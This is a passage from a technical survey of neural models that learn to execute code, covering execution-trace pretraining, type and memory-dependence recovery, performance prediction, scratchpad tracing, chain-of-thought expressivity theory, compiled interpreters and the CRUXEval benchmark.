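Pei and colleagues first trained a transformer on execution traces. Real traces are difficult to get because the rest of the program normally prepares a function's inputs. They instead started each function directly, with random numbers in the registers and in any memory it read. Their tracer skips jumps and calls that lead outside the function, and stops when the function returns or 30 seconds have passed. The resulting "micro-traces" contain situations that could never arise in a normal run, so they are a poor record of what the function does, but each instruction still has its true effect. For example, `add rax, 7` adds 7 to `rax` even when `rax`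 contains a random number.

The network receives the instructions together with the value of each register just before it is used. Training hides random parts of both, and the network has to fill them in. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $c_i$ the correct piece of code at position $i$, and $v_{i1},\dots,v_{i8}$ the eight bytes of the correct value, training minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in M}\left(-\log p(c_i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} \log p(v_{ij})\right)$$

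With $\alpha = 1/8$, the eight bytes of a value together count as much as one piece of code. Splitting values into bytes lets the network make eight predictions with 256 possibilities each, instead of one with $2^{64}$.

One example comes from PuTTY, a program for connecting to remote computers. The values are in hexadecimal, where the digits run from 0 to f:

| Instruction | `rax` before it executes |
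|---|---|
| `sub rax, rcx` | 70001a3b |
| `add rax, 7` | 4c0469a (hidden) |
| `add rax, rcx` | 4c046a1 |
| next instruction | 70001a42 |

Since `rcx` contains 6b3fd3a1, the subtraction gives 4c0469a. The network gave the correct last byte, 9a, a probability of 86%. Pei and colleagues take this as a sign that the network approximately understands `sub`, but it could have found the answer by subtracting 7 from the value in the next row. Filling a gap when later values are visible is easier than predicting output, which would require the network to do the long subtraction.

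Across 10,000 test functions, the network's average confidence in the correct answer was about 0.48, compared with 0.004 for guessing a byte at random. Random guessing is a weak baseline because three of the four processor families in the study are 32-bit, so at least four of the eight bytes in each of their register values are always zero.

For the matching task, the network takes only instructions as input, without values, so the code doesn't have to run. It averages its internal vectors into one vector per function, and further training brings the vectors of matching functions closer together. Pei and colleagues compiled 13 open-source projects for four processor families at four levels of optimization, which produced about 1.47 million functions. They also obfuscated code, deliberately complicating it without changing what it does.

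The main measure was the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching pair; random guessing would give 0.5. Trex reached 0.992 across processors and 0.958 when processor, optimization and obfuscation could all differ. SAFE, a system trained only on unexecuted code, had a published score of 0.992 across processors on the OpenSSL encryption library, but scored 0.976 on Pei and colleagues' larger test set.

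A stricter test is how often the true match ranks first. Asm2Vec, the baseline here, also learns only from unexecuted code:

| Difference between the two versions | Trex | Asm2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| High and highest optimization | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| No optimization and highest | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Substituted instructions | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| Several obfuscations combined | 93.0% | 81.4% |

Trex's lead is small when the two versions look alike, but exceeds ten points when they look very different and knowledge of what instructions do should matter most. The Asm2Vec figures come from the Asm2Vec paper because Pei and colleagues could not reproduce them.

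Experiments that left out parts of the training give better evidence of the role of execution. Leaving out the first stage lowered the main score by 15.7% on average, while keeping that stage but removing all the values lowered it by 7.2%. So slightly more than half of that stage's benefit came from reading a lot of machine code, and the rest came from learning to predict values.

Pei and colleagues also searched the firmware of 180 devices for 16 known vulnerabilities. They checked the ten closest matches for each vulnerability by hand and confirmed all 16 in one TP-Link router and most of them in devices from three other manufacturers. Nobody had reported the vulnerabilities in these devices before.

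### Recovering types and memory dependences

StateFormer, by Pei, Guan and colleagues (2021), uses a harder version of the same exercise to recover the types that the compiler discarded. It hides 80% of the values but none of the instructions. One example has four instructions:

```
inc ecx
add ecx, 3
xor ecx, ecx
mov ebx, ecx
```

The network is given only that `ecx` is 4 after the second instruction. Reversing the instructions shows that `ecx` was 1 before the addition and 0 at the start. The later instruction `xor ecx, ecx` sets it to 0 regardless of its previous value, and the last instruction copies that 0 into `ebx`. The network also has to predict which instructions execute, which requires evaluating jump conditions.

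This helps with predicting types because a value's type affects how a program handles it. If a register goes up by 1 on each pass through a loop and the program multiplies it by 4 to compute a memory address, the program is probably going through an array of 4-byte integers. Networks trained without execution can rely on accidental clues. An earlier system, EKLAVYA, misclassified a pointer as an integer mainly because of an unrelated call elsewhere in the function.

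StateFormer distinguishes 35 types. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of types it finds, was 77.9%. On OpenSSL, with the task limited to 17 types, it scored 14.6 points higher on average than Debin, a system based on a probabilistic model. Pei and colleagues report that predicting states in the first stage of training improved type recovery by 33%. Unlike Trex's first stage, StateFormer's included the functions later used for testing, though without their types.

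Other methods have since recovered types well without learned execution. *TRex* (Bosamiya, Woo and Parno, 2025), which is unrelated to Trex, deduces types from the way code behaves. It produced better types than the widely used tool Ghidra on 123 of 125 programs. Seidel, Thomas and Rieck (2026) use statistics of short instruction sequences to recover composite types, which group several values. Their system performs about as well as the state of the art and runs 70 to 2,300 times faster. Learning to execute can provide evidence about types, but these results suggest that it isn't necessary.

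Memory dependence, or whether two instructions can use the same place in memory, is determined more directly by values. *NeuDep* (Pei, She and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of `mov [rax], rbx`, which writes to memory, and `mov rdi, [0x3]`, which reads from address 3. The second depends on the first if `rax` contains 3, but not if it contains 5. No algorithm can determine this exactly for every program, so traditional tools calculate a range of possible addresses for each instruction. These ranges often grow until almost any two instructions seem to depend on each other.

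NeuDep learns from traces as Trex does, but also receives the address of every instruction, because compiled code often refers to data by its distance from the current instruction. Its tracer forces execution into branches that earlier runs missed, and reverses the condition in the branch instruction so that the trace still matches the code. After training on traces, the network learns to classify pairs of instructions without being given any values.

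NeuDep found 1.5 times as many dependences as the next best tool. Ghidra raised fewer false alarms but found less than a third as many dependences. The first stage of training raised the share of known dependences that NeuDep found from 82% to 92% and reduced false alarms from 1,477 to 1,013. Some of these false alarms may be real dependences, since the reference list contains only those that occurred in actual runs.

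NeuDep found 155 of 226 dependences in the web server Nginx, which shared no code with the training projects. A version trained on other parts of Nginx found 164, so training on the same project helped only a little. The first version missed almost a third of the dependences, so an analyst who needs to be sure that two instructions never interfere cannot rely on it.

### Guessing a processor's next step

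Processors constantly predict what a program will do next. A processor often reaches a conditional jump before the condition has been evaluated. It then predicts which branch the program will take and continues along it, discarding the work done since if the prediction was wrong. It also tries to fetch data from memory before the program requests it, which requires predicting the next address.

Standard predictors rely on history, such as how often the program has taken a particular jump. Shi and colleagues instead gave a network the current program state. They turned machine code into a control flow graph with added links between uses of the same register, and set the starting states of some nodes from the values of registers and recently used memory. The network is a gated graph neural network, a type that Bieber and colleagues later used as a baseline.

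This is in one way much easier than output prediction, because the network receives the true state before every prediction and predicts only one step ahead. A mistake therefore cannot affect the next prediction.

On a standard set of programs for testing processors, the network made 26% fewer wrong branch predictions than a widely used type of predictor. At predicting memory addresses, where all 64 bits had to be right, it was 45% better than the previous best method. Shi and colleagues trained a separate network for each program on the first 70% of the recorded states and tested it on the last 30%, so the results show that a network can learn the behavior of one program. They don't show that it learned how machine code behaves in general. The network is also far too slow to work inside a processor, though Shi and colleagues did not aim for that.

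Shi and colleagues used a small loop to test whether the form of the numbers given to a network affects its predictions. The loop runs until a counter reaches a limit $k$, and the network has to predict every jump, including the last. A predictor with only examples of the loop continuing gets the last jump wrong. They trained simple networks on $k = 1, 4, 7, \dots, 37$ and tested them on every value up to 80.

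A network that treated each number as a separate symbol succeeded only on the limits it had trained on. Networks that received ordinary numbers or binary digits also succeeded on the limits in between, and the binary version worked furthest beyond 37. Its range was still bounded, because each binary digit has to change during training. Numbers up to 37 use six binary digits, which are enough to write 63, but 64 needs a seventh.

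Shi and colleagues also used what the network had learned from branch prediction to sort programs by the problem they solve. It sorted 96.0% of the 150 test programs correctly, one program more than a system trained on far more code, which scored 95.3%.

### The result of a block and its cost

Mendis, Renda and colleagues (2018), in *Ithemal*, predict how long code takes instead of what it computes. One of their examples has two instructions:

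```
shl rbx, 2
mov rdi, rbx
```

The first instruction shifts the bits of `rbx` two places left, which multiplies it by 4, and the second copies the result into `rdi`. The result is 20 if `rbx` starts at 5 and 28 if it starts at 7. Ithemal never receives the starting value. It predicts that 100 repetitions will take 83 clock cycles, which is what Mendis and colleagues measured.

Predicting the number of cycles requires a different kind of knowledge. The copy has to wait for the multiplication, but a shortcut in the processor reduces the wait. llvm-mca, which uses hand-written rules, predicts 50 cycles because Intel's documentation gives a figure that assumes no waiting. Intel's tool, IACA, predicts 96.

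Ithemal learned from measured times for about 1.4 million short blocks of code. One LSTM turns the parts of each instruction into a vector, and a second LSTM reads these vectors in order and estimates the time. The average errors on three generations of Intel processor were as follows:

| Processor | Ithemal | llvm-mca | IACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy Bridge | 8.9% | 18.1% | not supported |
| Haswell | 8.9% | 20.0% | 20.9% |
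| Skylake | 7.9% | 23.9% | 16.7% |

Ithemal processed 560 instructions per second, compared with 13 when measuring them on the processor. Predicting a program's timing can be much faster than measuring it because a reliable measurement needs many runs, whereas one run is enough to get a program's result.

Mendis and colleagues consider only blocks without jumps and assume that the data are already in the processor's fastest cache. The time for a whole program also depends on how often each block runs, so a network that predicts the total must also predict how many passes each loop makes.

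Ithemal has to learn which instructions depend on which. *GRANITE* (2022) gives these dependences directly to a graph network, on the grounds that existing tools can easily extract them. It is not obvious that this should help, since Mendis and colleagues had tried a network that followed only the dependences, and it did worse than one that read the instructions in order. This was probably because real processors are also sensitive to the order. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses language models in place of selected timing runs of GPU kernels, the programs that perform heavy computation on graphics processors.

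### Predicting the next screen

Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralOS*, applied the idea to a whole desktop computer. Their network receives the user's mouse movements, clicks and key presses and generates the screen that should come next. No operating system runs underneath. If $x_t$ is the screen at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the user's input, the network learns

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1},\ a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

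This has the same form as the formula for writing an answer character by character, with screens in place of characters.

In this design, a recurrent network made of two LSTMs tracks the computer's state, including open applications and windows hidden behind others. A second network, which works like an image generator, draws the screen. The state is tracked separately because the last screen does not always contain the information needed to draw the next one. For example, Firefox can take up to 30 frames to open, or two seconds at 15 frames per second, and the recurrent network has to retain the double click during that time. When Rivard and colleagues trained both networks together from the start, the drawing network did not use the state, so they trained the recurrent network alone first.

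The training data were about 1,000 hours of 30-second recordings from a simplified Ubuntu desktop with four applications. An AI agent produced 2,000 of the recordings and random input produced 120,000. The random recordings were necessary because the agent nearly always clicked after moving the mouse to a window's close button. A network trained only on the agent's recordings associated closing with the mouse's arrival instead of the click, so it closed windows as soon as the mouse reached the button.

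NeuralOS reliably handles starting applications and opening and closing folders. It also draws the mouse pointer accurately, but only because Rivard and colleagues added a map that marks the pointer's position with a blurred spot. Without the map, the pointer was often hundreds of pixels from its correct position. Drawing the pointer correctly requires no memory, because the user's input includes its position at every step.

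The generated screens become less accurate over longer sessions because each one depends on earlier generated screens, so errors accumulate. The same problem occurs in text models trained with teacher forcing. During training, Rivard and colleagues occasionally replaced the most recent correct screen with one the network had generated, to reduce this accumulation of errors. The network also handles fine-grained keyboard input poorly, which they attribute to limited computing power.

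A convincing screen is weak evidence that the program it shows is running. Rivard and colleagues trained NeuralOS to generate screens of the game Doom being opened, played and closed, although Doom was never installed on the computers they recorded. They combined artificial desktop recordings with footage from a separate version of the game. The network learned how Doom looks when a player walks or shoots, but it had no game program to follow.

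*Neural Computers* (2026) proposes a more ambitious goal, a network whose internal state takes over the computer's memory, computation, input and output together. According to the paper, most existing simulators of this kind still keep the state that programs run on outside the network. The first prototypes are video models, and the researchers expect a full solution to need a fundamentally new design.

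Such a machine would have to predict program output in ordinary use. If a user typed the five-line program from 2014 into its terminal, the correct next screen would show 25011, and a screen showing any other number would be wrong, however realistic it looked.

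## 2021: language models that write out the execution step by step

Most networks before 2021 learned to execute programs from examples that researchers generated for that purpose. Large language models learn about code mainly from ordinary text, and by 2021 they could write short programs from a description. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model that could write such programs could also predict what they return.

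Their largest model had 137 billion parameters and was trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Less than 1% of the text came from pages containing code. To test the model, they collected MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 tasks for beginners, each with a short description, a correct Python function and three tests. The model received a few solved tasks in its prompt and wrote 80 programs for each new task. For 59.6% of the tasks, at least one program passed all three tests.

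The same model was much worse at predicting outputs. Austin and colleagues gave it different kinds of information about a function and asked for the output on one test input, which had to match exactly:

| Information in the prompt | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Code | 16.4% |
| Two other tests | 27.2% |
| Description and two other tests | 28.6% |
| Code and two other tests | 28.8% |

The model did better with two tests alone than with the code alone, even though the code fully determines the output and the tests only hint at it. Adding the code to the tests raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. The model probably guessed many of its correct answers from the outputs in the tests it was shown. For example, one MBPP function checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its three tests use 70, 23 and 73, and only 73 passes, because 73 = 2 × 37 − 1. Always answering "False" is therefore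 right on two of the three tests and requires no arithmetic.

In a second experiment, the model had to give correct outputs for two inputs to the same function. With only the code in the prompt, its score fell from 16.4% for one input to 8.6% for both. A model that could reliably execute some of the functions would have lost much less. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised the single-input score to only 20.8%.

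### A trace in ordinary text

Nye and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the MBPP study, used a model of the same size but changed what it had to write. Instead of giving the output immediately, Nye and colleagues' model first writes the execution trace in a scratchpad. The following function resembles their synthetic programs:

```
def f(v0):
    v0 += 1
    v3 = 2
    while v3 > 0:
        v3 -= 1
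        v0 *= 2
    return v0

output = f(5)
```

Slightly shortened, the model's trace for this function should be:

| Line | State after the line |
|---|---|
| `output = f(5)` | `{"v0": 5}` |
| `v0 += 1` | `{"v0": 6}` |
| `v3 = 2` | `{"v0": 6, "v3": 2}` |
| `while v3 > 0:` | `{"v0": 6, "v3": 2}` |
| `v3 -= 1` | `{"v0": 6, "v3": 1}` |
| `v0 *= 2` | `{"v0": 12, "v3": 1}` |
| `while v3 > 0:` | `{"v0": 12, "v3": 1}` |
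| `v3 -= 1` | `{"v0": 12, "v3": 0}` |
| `v0 *= 2` | `{"v0": 24, "v3": 0}` |
| `while v3 > 0:` | `{"v0": 24, "v3": 0}` |
| `return v0` | `{"output": 24}` |

Each row is a small prediction task. To double `v0` the second time, the model needs only the line `v0 *= 2` and the 12 it wrote two rows earlier. At the last `while`, the state it has just written contains `"v3": 0`, so the next line must be `return v0`. The training text now includes the correct branch decisions, which Bieber and colleagues' network had to learn to make without being shown them.

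### Results on synthetic programs

Nye and colleagues adapted Bieber and colleagues' synthetic programs, which contained simple loops, if-statements and the numbers 0, 1 and 2. They used 400 programs for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. They also tried few-shot prompting, where the model gets three worked examples in its prompt and no further training.

| Method | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
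| Direct prediction | 11% | 20% |
| Written trace | 26.5% | 41.5% |

The 26.5% depends on a more lenient scoring rule. Without fine-tuning, the model repeatedly named the final value `v0` instead of `output`, and it would have scored almost zero under the normal rule. The fine-tuned scores don't depend on the lenient rule, and with fine-tuning the trace roughly doubled accuracy. The model still failed on more than half of these very simple programs, but it was trained on only 400 programs, compared with the five million that Bieber and colleagues used.

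### Results on programs written by people

The MBPP programs are more varied, using text, lists, dictionaries, imported libraries and recursive functions. Their traces can be long, and the model could write at most 512 tokens. Only 212 of the 500 test tasks had traces that fitted this limit for all three inputs, so Nye and colleagues compared the methods on those. The limit in practice affects only the scratchpad method, because a direct answer doesn't include a trace.

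The model first learned from the 374 MBPP training tasks alone. Nye and colleagues then added data from three sources:

- They had the model write 80 programs for each training task and ran these in an interpreter, which gave about 17,000 new programs. Many did not solve the task, but this doesn't matter for learning to execute, because the trace records what the program actually does.
- They extracted 670,904 traces from CodeNet, a collection of programs that people had submitted to coding problems. If a program crashed, the trace ended with the error message.
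- They used about nine million examples of a single line changing some variables. For example, if `b` is 15, the line `b = b // 2` makes it 7.

| Training data | Method | Tasks with all three outputs right | Single outputs right | Single traces right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Direct | 10.3% | 22.0% | – |
| MBPP | Trace | 5.1% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| MBPP and the model's programs | Direct | 5.1% | 12.3% | – |
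| MBPP and the model's programs | Trace | 17.3% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| All sources | Trace | 26.6% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

When trained on MBPP alone, the scratchpad model solved only half as many tasks as the direct model, even though it got slightly more individual outputs right. It produced the right output in 24.6% of cases but a fully correct trace in only 6.7%, so nearly three quarters of its correct outputs followed a trace with at least one mistake. After training on all the data, about nine in ten of its correct outputs came with a perfect trace, which made a correct output much better evidence of correct execution.

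The fairest comparison is between 17.3% and 5.1%, because both methods had the same added programs. Nye and colleagues do not report results for a direct model trained on CodeNet and the single lines, so some of the difference between 26.6% and 10.3% may come from the training data. If all 288 tasks with longer traces counted as failures, the best scratchpad model would have solved about 11% of the full test set.

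Learning to trace also made the model somewhat worse at writing code. The share of MBPP tasks for which at least one of the model's 80 programs was correct fell from 62% to 54%. When Austin and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model to predict outputs directly, its code writing improved slightly. They used only 5,236 training examples, so the much larger amount of tracing data may have caused the drop in Nye and colleagues' experiment.

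### Why the written steps help

A model that learns from traces gets more information during training and does more computation when it answers. Nye and colleagues used addition to separate these two effects. They trained a model to write out sums column by column, then trained it further to give only the answer. It did no better than a model that had never seen the column-by-column work, so the advantage seems to come mostly from writing the steps at test time. They ran this experiment only on addition, with far smaller models than the one they used for Python.

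Each written token adds a forward pass, so computation grows with the length of the trace. The text also serves as memory. In the example above, the model doesn't have to keep the 12 in its internal vectors from one row to the next, because it can use attention to retrieve the number from the text.

Written numbers also stay exact, whereas the memory weights of a Neural Turing Machine can blur. A model that has written `12` starts the next step from 12, even if its internal vectors also gave some weight to 13. If it writes `13` by mistake, the next step starts from 13.

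The scratchpad also changes the order of the work. For 29 + 57, the model first adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, and then writes 86. Without the scratchpad, it would have to write the 8 first and work out the carry internally. Nye and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on nine- and ten-digit numbers. The models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved as they got larger.

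A model must be very reliable at each step to get a long trace right. The 2014 loop with `range(800)` takes 1,604 steps. If errors are independent, a model needs an error rate of about one per 2,300 steps to have an even chance of getting them all right. Nye and colleagues' format repeats every variable after every line, which quickly fills the context window. Later trace formats are more compact.

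### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nye and colleagues suspected that the fixed number of layers limits what a model can work out before it has to answer, and theorists have since made this idea precise. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that a transformer without written intermediate steps, also called a chain of thought, can do no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. In a constant-depth circuit, the number of layers of gates stays the same for inputs of every length, although the layers can get wider. A few layers of these gates can add up a long list of numbers, which is the main operation in attention, so a fixed number of transformer layers corresponds to a fixed number of circuit layers. The proof assumes that the number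 of digits in each of the network's internal values grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

Sah (2026) points out in *A CPU Inside an LLM* that these circuits can multiply long lists of numbers and divide numbers of any length. They can also handle the carries in long addition, so the bound doesn't explain why Nye and colleagues' direct models failed on nine-digit sums.

Following a sequence of reassignments is harder:

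```
1  a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
2  a, b, c, d, e = b, c, a, d, e
3  a, b, c, d, e = a, b, d, e, c
4  a, b, c, d, e = e, b, c, d, a
5  print(a)
```

Each line from 2 to 4 rearranges the five values. After line 2 they are 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. After line 3 they are 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and after line 4 they are 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, so the program prints 1. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses programs of this kind to test long executions, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) treats tracking such rearrangements as central to evaluating Python code in general. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), tracking rearrangements of five or more items is at least as hard as every other state-tracking problem in a class called NC¹. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot solve all problems in that class. If they are right, no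 transformer with a fixed number of layers can correctly answer programs of this kind at every length without writing out intermediate steps.

A transformer can still solve the problem if the number of layers grows slowly with the length of the program. Lines 2 and 3 together have the same effect as the single line `a, b, c, d, e = b, c, d, e, a`. Combining each pair of neighbouring lines this way halves the length of the program, so ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 lines. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that this kind of shortcut exists for every finite automaton.

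The same calculation shows that the bound hardly limits what transformers can do with short programs. Sah lists IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, a fairly small language model, as having 40 layers. If one round of combining took two layers, 40 layers would be enough for 20 rounds, or about a million lines. A transformer of that depth could therefore in principle handle any such program that fits in its input, and a failure on ten lines would have to come from something other than depth, most likely training. Trained transformers do fail in practice. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, wrote rearrangements as interactive Python sessions with print statements that sometimes reveal a variable. Some recurrent networks learned to track the values, but transformers did not.

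### How much the written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal then let the transformer write $t(n)$ tokens before it answers, where $n$ is the length of the input. Their main result is

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n))$$

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens. They also proved upper limits, and together these give a fairly complete picture:

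| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most what constant-depth threshold circuits can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most what a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can solve, and some harder problems |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

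A few written tokens therefore add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a number of tokens logarithmic in the input length would help. One token per line clearly helps. Five values have only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can follow the program above. The transformer can do the same by writing the current order after each line, because it can work out each new order from the previous order and the next line. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also concludes that a number of tokens proportional to the input length is enough for this problem.

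The hardest part of the proof is showing how the transformer finds the next line. Attention computes averages, so a count of 3 may reach the network as 3/10 at one position and 3/7 at another. Merrill and Sabharwal combine each count with a second fraction that has the same denominator:

$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\ y,\ -x,\ -y)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2y^2}}$$

Only the ratio of $x$ to $y$ matters, so the pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/7, 1/7) give the same vector, which represents the number 3. Multiplying two such vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives exactly 1 if the numbers are equal and less than 1 if they differ. For 3 and 4, the result is 0.997. The transformer can compare the number of orders it has already written with each program line's line number, and attend to the line that gives 1.

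For 1,000 and 1,001, the result differs from 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, too little for a standard 32-bit number to represent. The proof avoids this problem by letting the precision grow with the length of the text. It also assumes that attention uses only the positions with the highest score, however small their lead. It further assumes that each position attends only to earlier ones, and that a layer can rescale a chosen part of its input separately. The upper limits in the table don't depend on these assumptions about the design.

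The upper limits also apply to trained transformers that fit the model. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that training might never produce them.

A Turing machine is also an inefficient way to run ordinary programs, because it has to move along a tape to reach a stored value, whereas a normal computer can go straight to an address. Simulating $t$ steps of a normal computer in this way can take about $t^2$ tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete et al., 2026) avoids most of the extra tokens by having the transformer write a log of memory changes, each recorded as an address and a new value. The transformer reads a variable by using attention to find the latest entry with its address.

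For programs that run at least as long as their input, the number of tokens is then about $t \log^2 t$, or $t \log t$ if the program doesn't multiply or divide. Ignoring constant factors, $t \log t$ is roughly 17,000 tokens for the 1,604-step loop, down from about 2.6 million. Li and colleagues proved these bounds for transformers whose vectors get wider as the input grows, and for two designs that extend the ordinary transformer. One passes vectors as well as text from step to step, and the other adds a recurrent layer. It is still unknown whether a standard transformer of fixed width can be equally efficient.

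### Interpreters built into the weights

Some researchers have gone beyond existence proofs and written down the weights of a transformer that works as an interpreter. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, built one for a language with a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which is short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". The instruction SUBLEQ(a, b, c) does the following:

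$$\text{mem}[b] \leftarrow \text{mem}[b] - \text{mem}[a], \quad \text{then go to instruction } c \text{ if } \text{mem}[b] \leq 0$$

Otherwise, the next instruction follows. With enough memory, this one instruction can express any computation. The loop from the 2014 program, which adds 920 to `j` eight times, takes three instructions:

```
1  SUBLEQ(m, j, 2)
2  SUBLEQ(one, k, 4)
3  SUBLEQ(z, z, 1)
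```

At the start, `m` is −920, `j` is 8584, `one` is 1, `k` is 8 and `z` is 0. Instruction 1 subtracts −920 from `j`, which makes it 9504. Instruction 2 lowers the counter `k` to 7. Instruction 3 subtracts `z` from itself, and since the result is 0, execution returns to instruction 1. On the eighth pass, `k` reaches 0 and instruction 2 leaves the loop with `j` at 15944.

The transformer's input is a table of vectors with separate parts for instructions, memory and temporary results. Each pass through its nine layers executes one instruction, and the output becomes the next input. The loop takes 23 passes. With 800 repetitions, it would take 2,399 passes through the same nine layers.

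Each position in the table has its own address, a vector of 1s and −1s, and the instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction. With eight positions, an address has three entries. An address scores 3 when compared with itself and at most 1 when compared with any other address. Attention can therefore copy the right instruction almost exactly, much as a Neural Turing Machine finds memory rows by content. Giannou and colleagues set the weights so that the remaining layers read the two numbers, subtract them, store the result and update the pointer.

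Later constructions run more practical languages. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes an eight-layer transformer that runs programs compiled from a subset of C, including a Sudoku solver and a playable game of Snake. Its 22 kinds of instruction all use the same subtraction circuit, and the earlier layers prepare the two numbers it subtracts. Turkcan checked the circuit on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. Integers are also eight bits by default, so the 2014 program, which starts from 8584, would need a larger configuration.

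Tzamos (2026) returns to written traces in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, with a seven-layer transformer that contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language to which C programs can be compiled. The transformer receives a program as text and writes out the changes in the machine's state, using at most five tokens per instruction. It has only about 64,000 parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary, yet Tzamos reports correct runs of millions of steps. Nye and colleagues' model had 137 billion parameters and got 41.9% of much shorter traces right. Python is far more complicated than WebAssembly, but the contrast suggests that the larger model's errors were not mainly due to having too few parameters.

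A trace of millions of steps would normally be very slow to write, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Tzamos uses keys with only two entries, so that a geometric search can find the best match without checking them all. To look up index $i$, the network compares the vector $(i, 1)$ with a key for every stored index $j$:

$$(i,\ 1) \cdot (2j,\ -j^2) = 2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

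The score is highest when $j = i$. (The post prints the second entry of the key as $j^2$, but it must be $-j^2$ for the method to work.) For $i = 5$, index 5 scores 25, while indices 4 and 6 score 24. The search time grows only with the logarithm of the trace length, and the network writes over 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor.

Other projects put the calculations inside existing language models. According to *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), QwenPU and Qwenputer each compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B. Sah adds circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to two language models without training, and the models can still write ordinary text. On problems with numbers of up to six digits, Granite 4.2 3B then answered 99.17% correctly and Qwen 3.5 4B answered 100% correctly.

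None of this shows that a trained model contains an interpreter. Giannou and colleagues suggested that language models might use similar internal routines, but warned that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". A model can learn any method that works on its training examples. For example, Price and colleagues found that most of their trained Neural GPUs failed on long carries, even though the design could handle them.

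Sah also fine-tuned Granite and Qwen on 12,800 examples of the same arithmetic problems. Granite then got 42.2% right and Qwen 61.7%, far below the versions with built-in circuits. The comparison is not exact, because adding the circuits also makes the network wider, and the fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps.

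## 2024 to 2026: benchmarks of code execution for language models

Until 2024, most groups that studied output prediction in language models chose their own test programs, which made their results hard to compare. CRUXEval, released by Gu and colleagues in January 2024, tested every model on the same 800 functions. GPT-4, the best model at the time, got 63% of the outputs right when it had to answer immediately. Two years later, GPT-5.2 got 99% right on a subset containing most of these functions. Newer benchmarks cover longer runs, intermediate states and code from real projects, and models make far more mistakes on them.

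### Building CRUXEval

Gu and colleagues used a language model, Code Llama 34B, to write the functions. In each prompt, they named one of 69 methods for Python strings, dictionaries and lists, and asked for a function that used it, along with five test inputs. This produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 input-output pairs.

For CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues kept only functions that a good programmer could work out in about a minute without notes. The code had to be 75 to 300 characters long, finish within two seconds and always give the same result. Floating-point numbers were not allowed, and integer operations other than the simplest needed at least one operand no larger than 3. CRUXEval therefore avoids the long arithmetic that the LSTMs of 2014 failed at. Gu and colleagues drew 800 functions at random from those that passed, which is enough to rank most pairs of models reliably, although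 a single model's score still has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

With its variables renamed, one of the 800 functions is:

```
def f(items):
    n = len(items)
    for k in range(1 - n, 0):
        items.append(items[k])
    return items
```

The input is `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]`. Since `n` is 5, `k` runs from −4 to −1. In Python, a negative position counts from the end of the list.

| `k` | `items[k]` | `items` afterwards |
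|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6] |
| −3 | 3 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3] |
| −2 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6] |
| −1 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6] |

GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, which is the original list followed by its last four numbers. That would be correct if the list did not grow during the loop. But each new number shifts the positions, so −3 no longer refers to the 1 it did at the start.

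For input prediction, the model receives the function's output and must find an input that produces it. This function takes a list of $n$ numbers and returns a list of $2n-1$ numbers that starts with the original $n$. The output here has nine numbers, so the input must be its first five. GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1]`, which produces a list of five numbers.

### From 63% to 99%

GPT-4's score for predicting outputs rose to 81.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context*, reports scores for newer models on a sample of 135 CRUXEval functions. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, report scores for newer models on the 684 functions for which they could also generate ten new inputs.

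| Model | Functions | Outputs right | Inputs right |
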